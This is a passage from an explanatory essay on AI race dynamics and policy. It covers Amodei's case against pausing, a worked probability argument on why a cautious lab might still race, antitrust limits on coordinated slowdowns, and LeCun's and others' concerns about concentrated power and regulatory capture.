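Rivals may also refuse to slow down. Amodei opposes stopping or pausing AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of that size. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

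A commenter on StanislavKrym's post explains why a cautious company might not slow down. Suppose it believes that AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if it gets there first and a 60% chance if someone else does. If both are equally likely, the overall chance is 70%. Slowing down alone might raise the 80% to 85% but cut the company's chance of being first to one in four, which would lower the overall chance to about 66%. If everyone slowed down and both figures rose by five points, the overall chance would rise from 70% to 75%.

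This argument supports coordination, but it is dangerous as a reason to race, because every company can believe that it is the safest. Competitors who coordinate by agreeing among themselves to slow down could be breaking antitrust law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such agreements are allowed. A law that applied to all of them would avoid this problem, at least within the United States.

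Restrictions could also give a few people too much power. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, warned in 2023 that fear of AI would lead to rules that left a few companies in control of it, which he considered a catastrophe in itself. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, makes a similar criticism of Amodei's new plan. Freedom Bunker reports that he told his followers the plan focuses heavily on whether AI has the right aims but ignores the officials who would be able to switch it off.

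Critics also accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which leading companies shape rules to keep competitors out. Amodei would apply the rules only to companies at or near the frontier, which should protect most start-ups, but he would let regulators decide where the frontier begins. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the accusation. UA.News quotes him as arguing that capture usually happens slowly and in private, and that business loses influence once an issue becomes politically important. Not everyone with a financial interest in AI favours restrictions. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips used to train new models, opposes a slowdown.

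LeCun's worry is hardest to answer where safety depends on controlling access to AI. Restrictions on closed models would last for years only if governments also restricted open ones. Doing both would leave the most capable AI with the few companies and officials whose power LeCun wants to limit.
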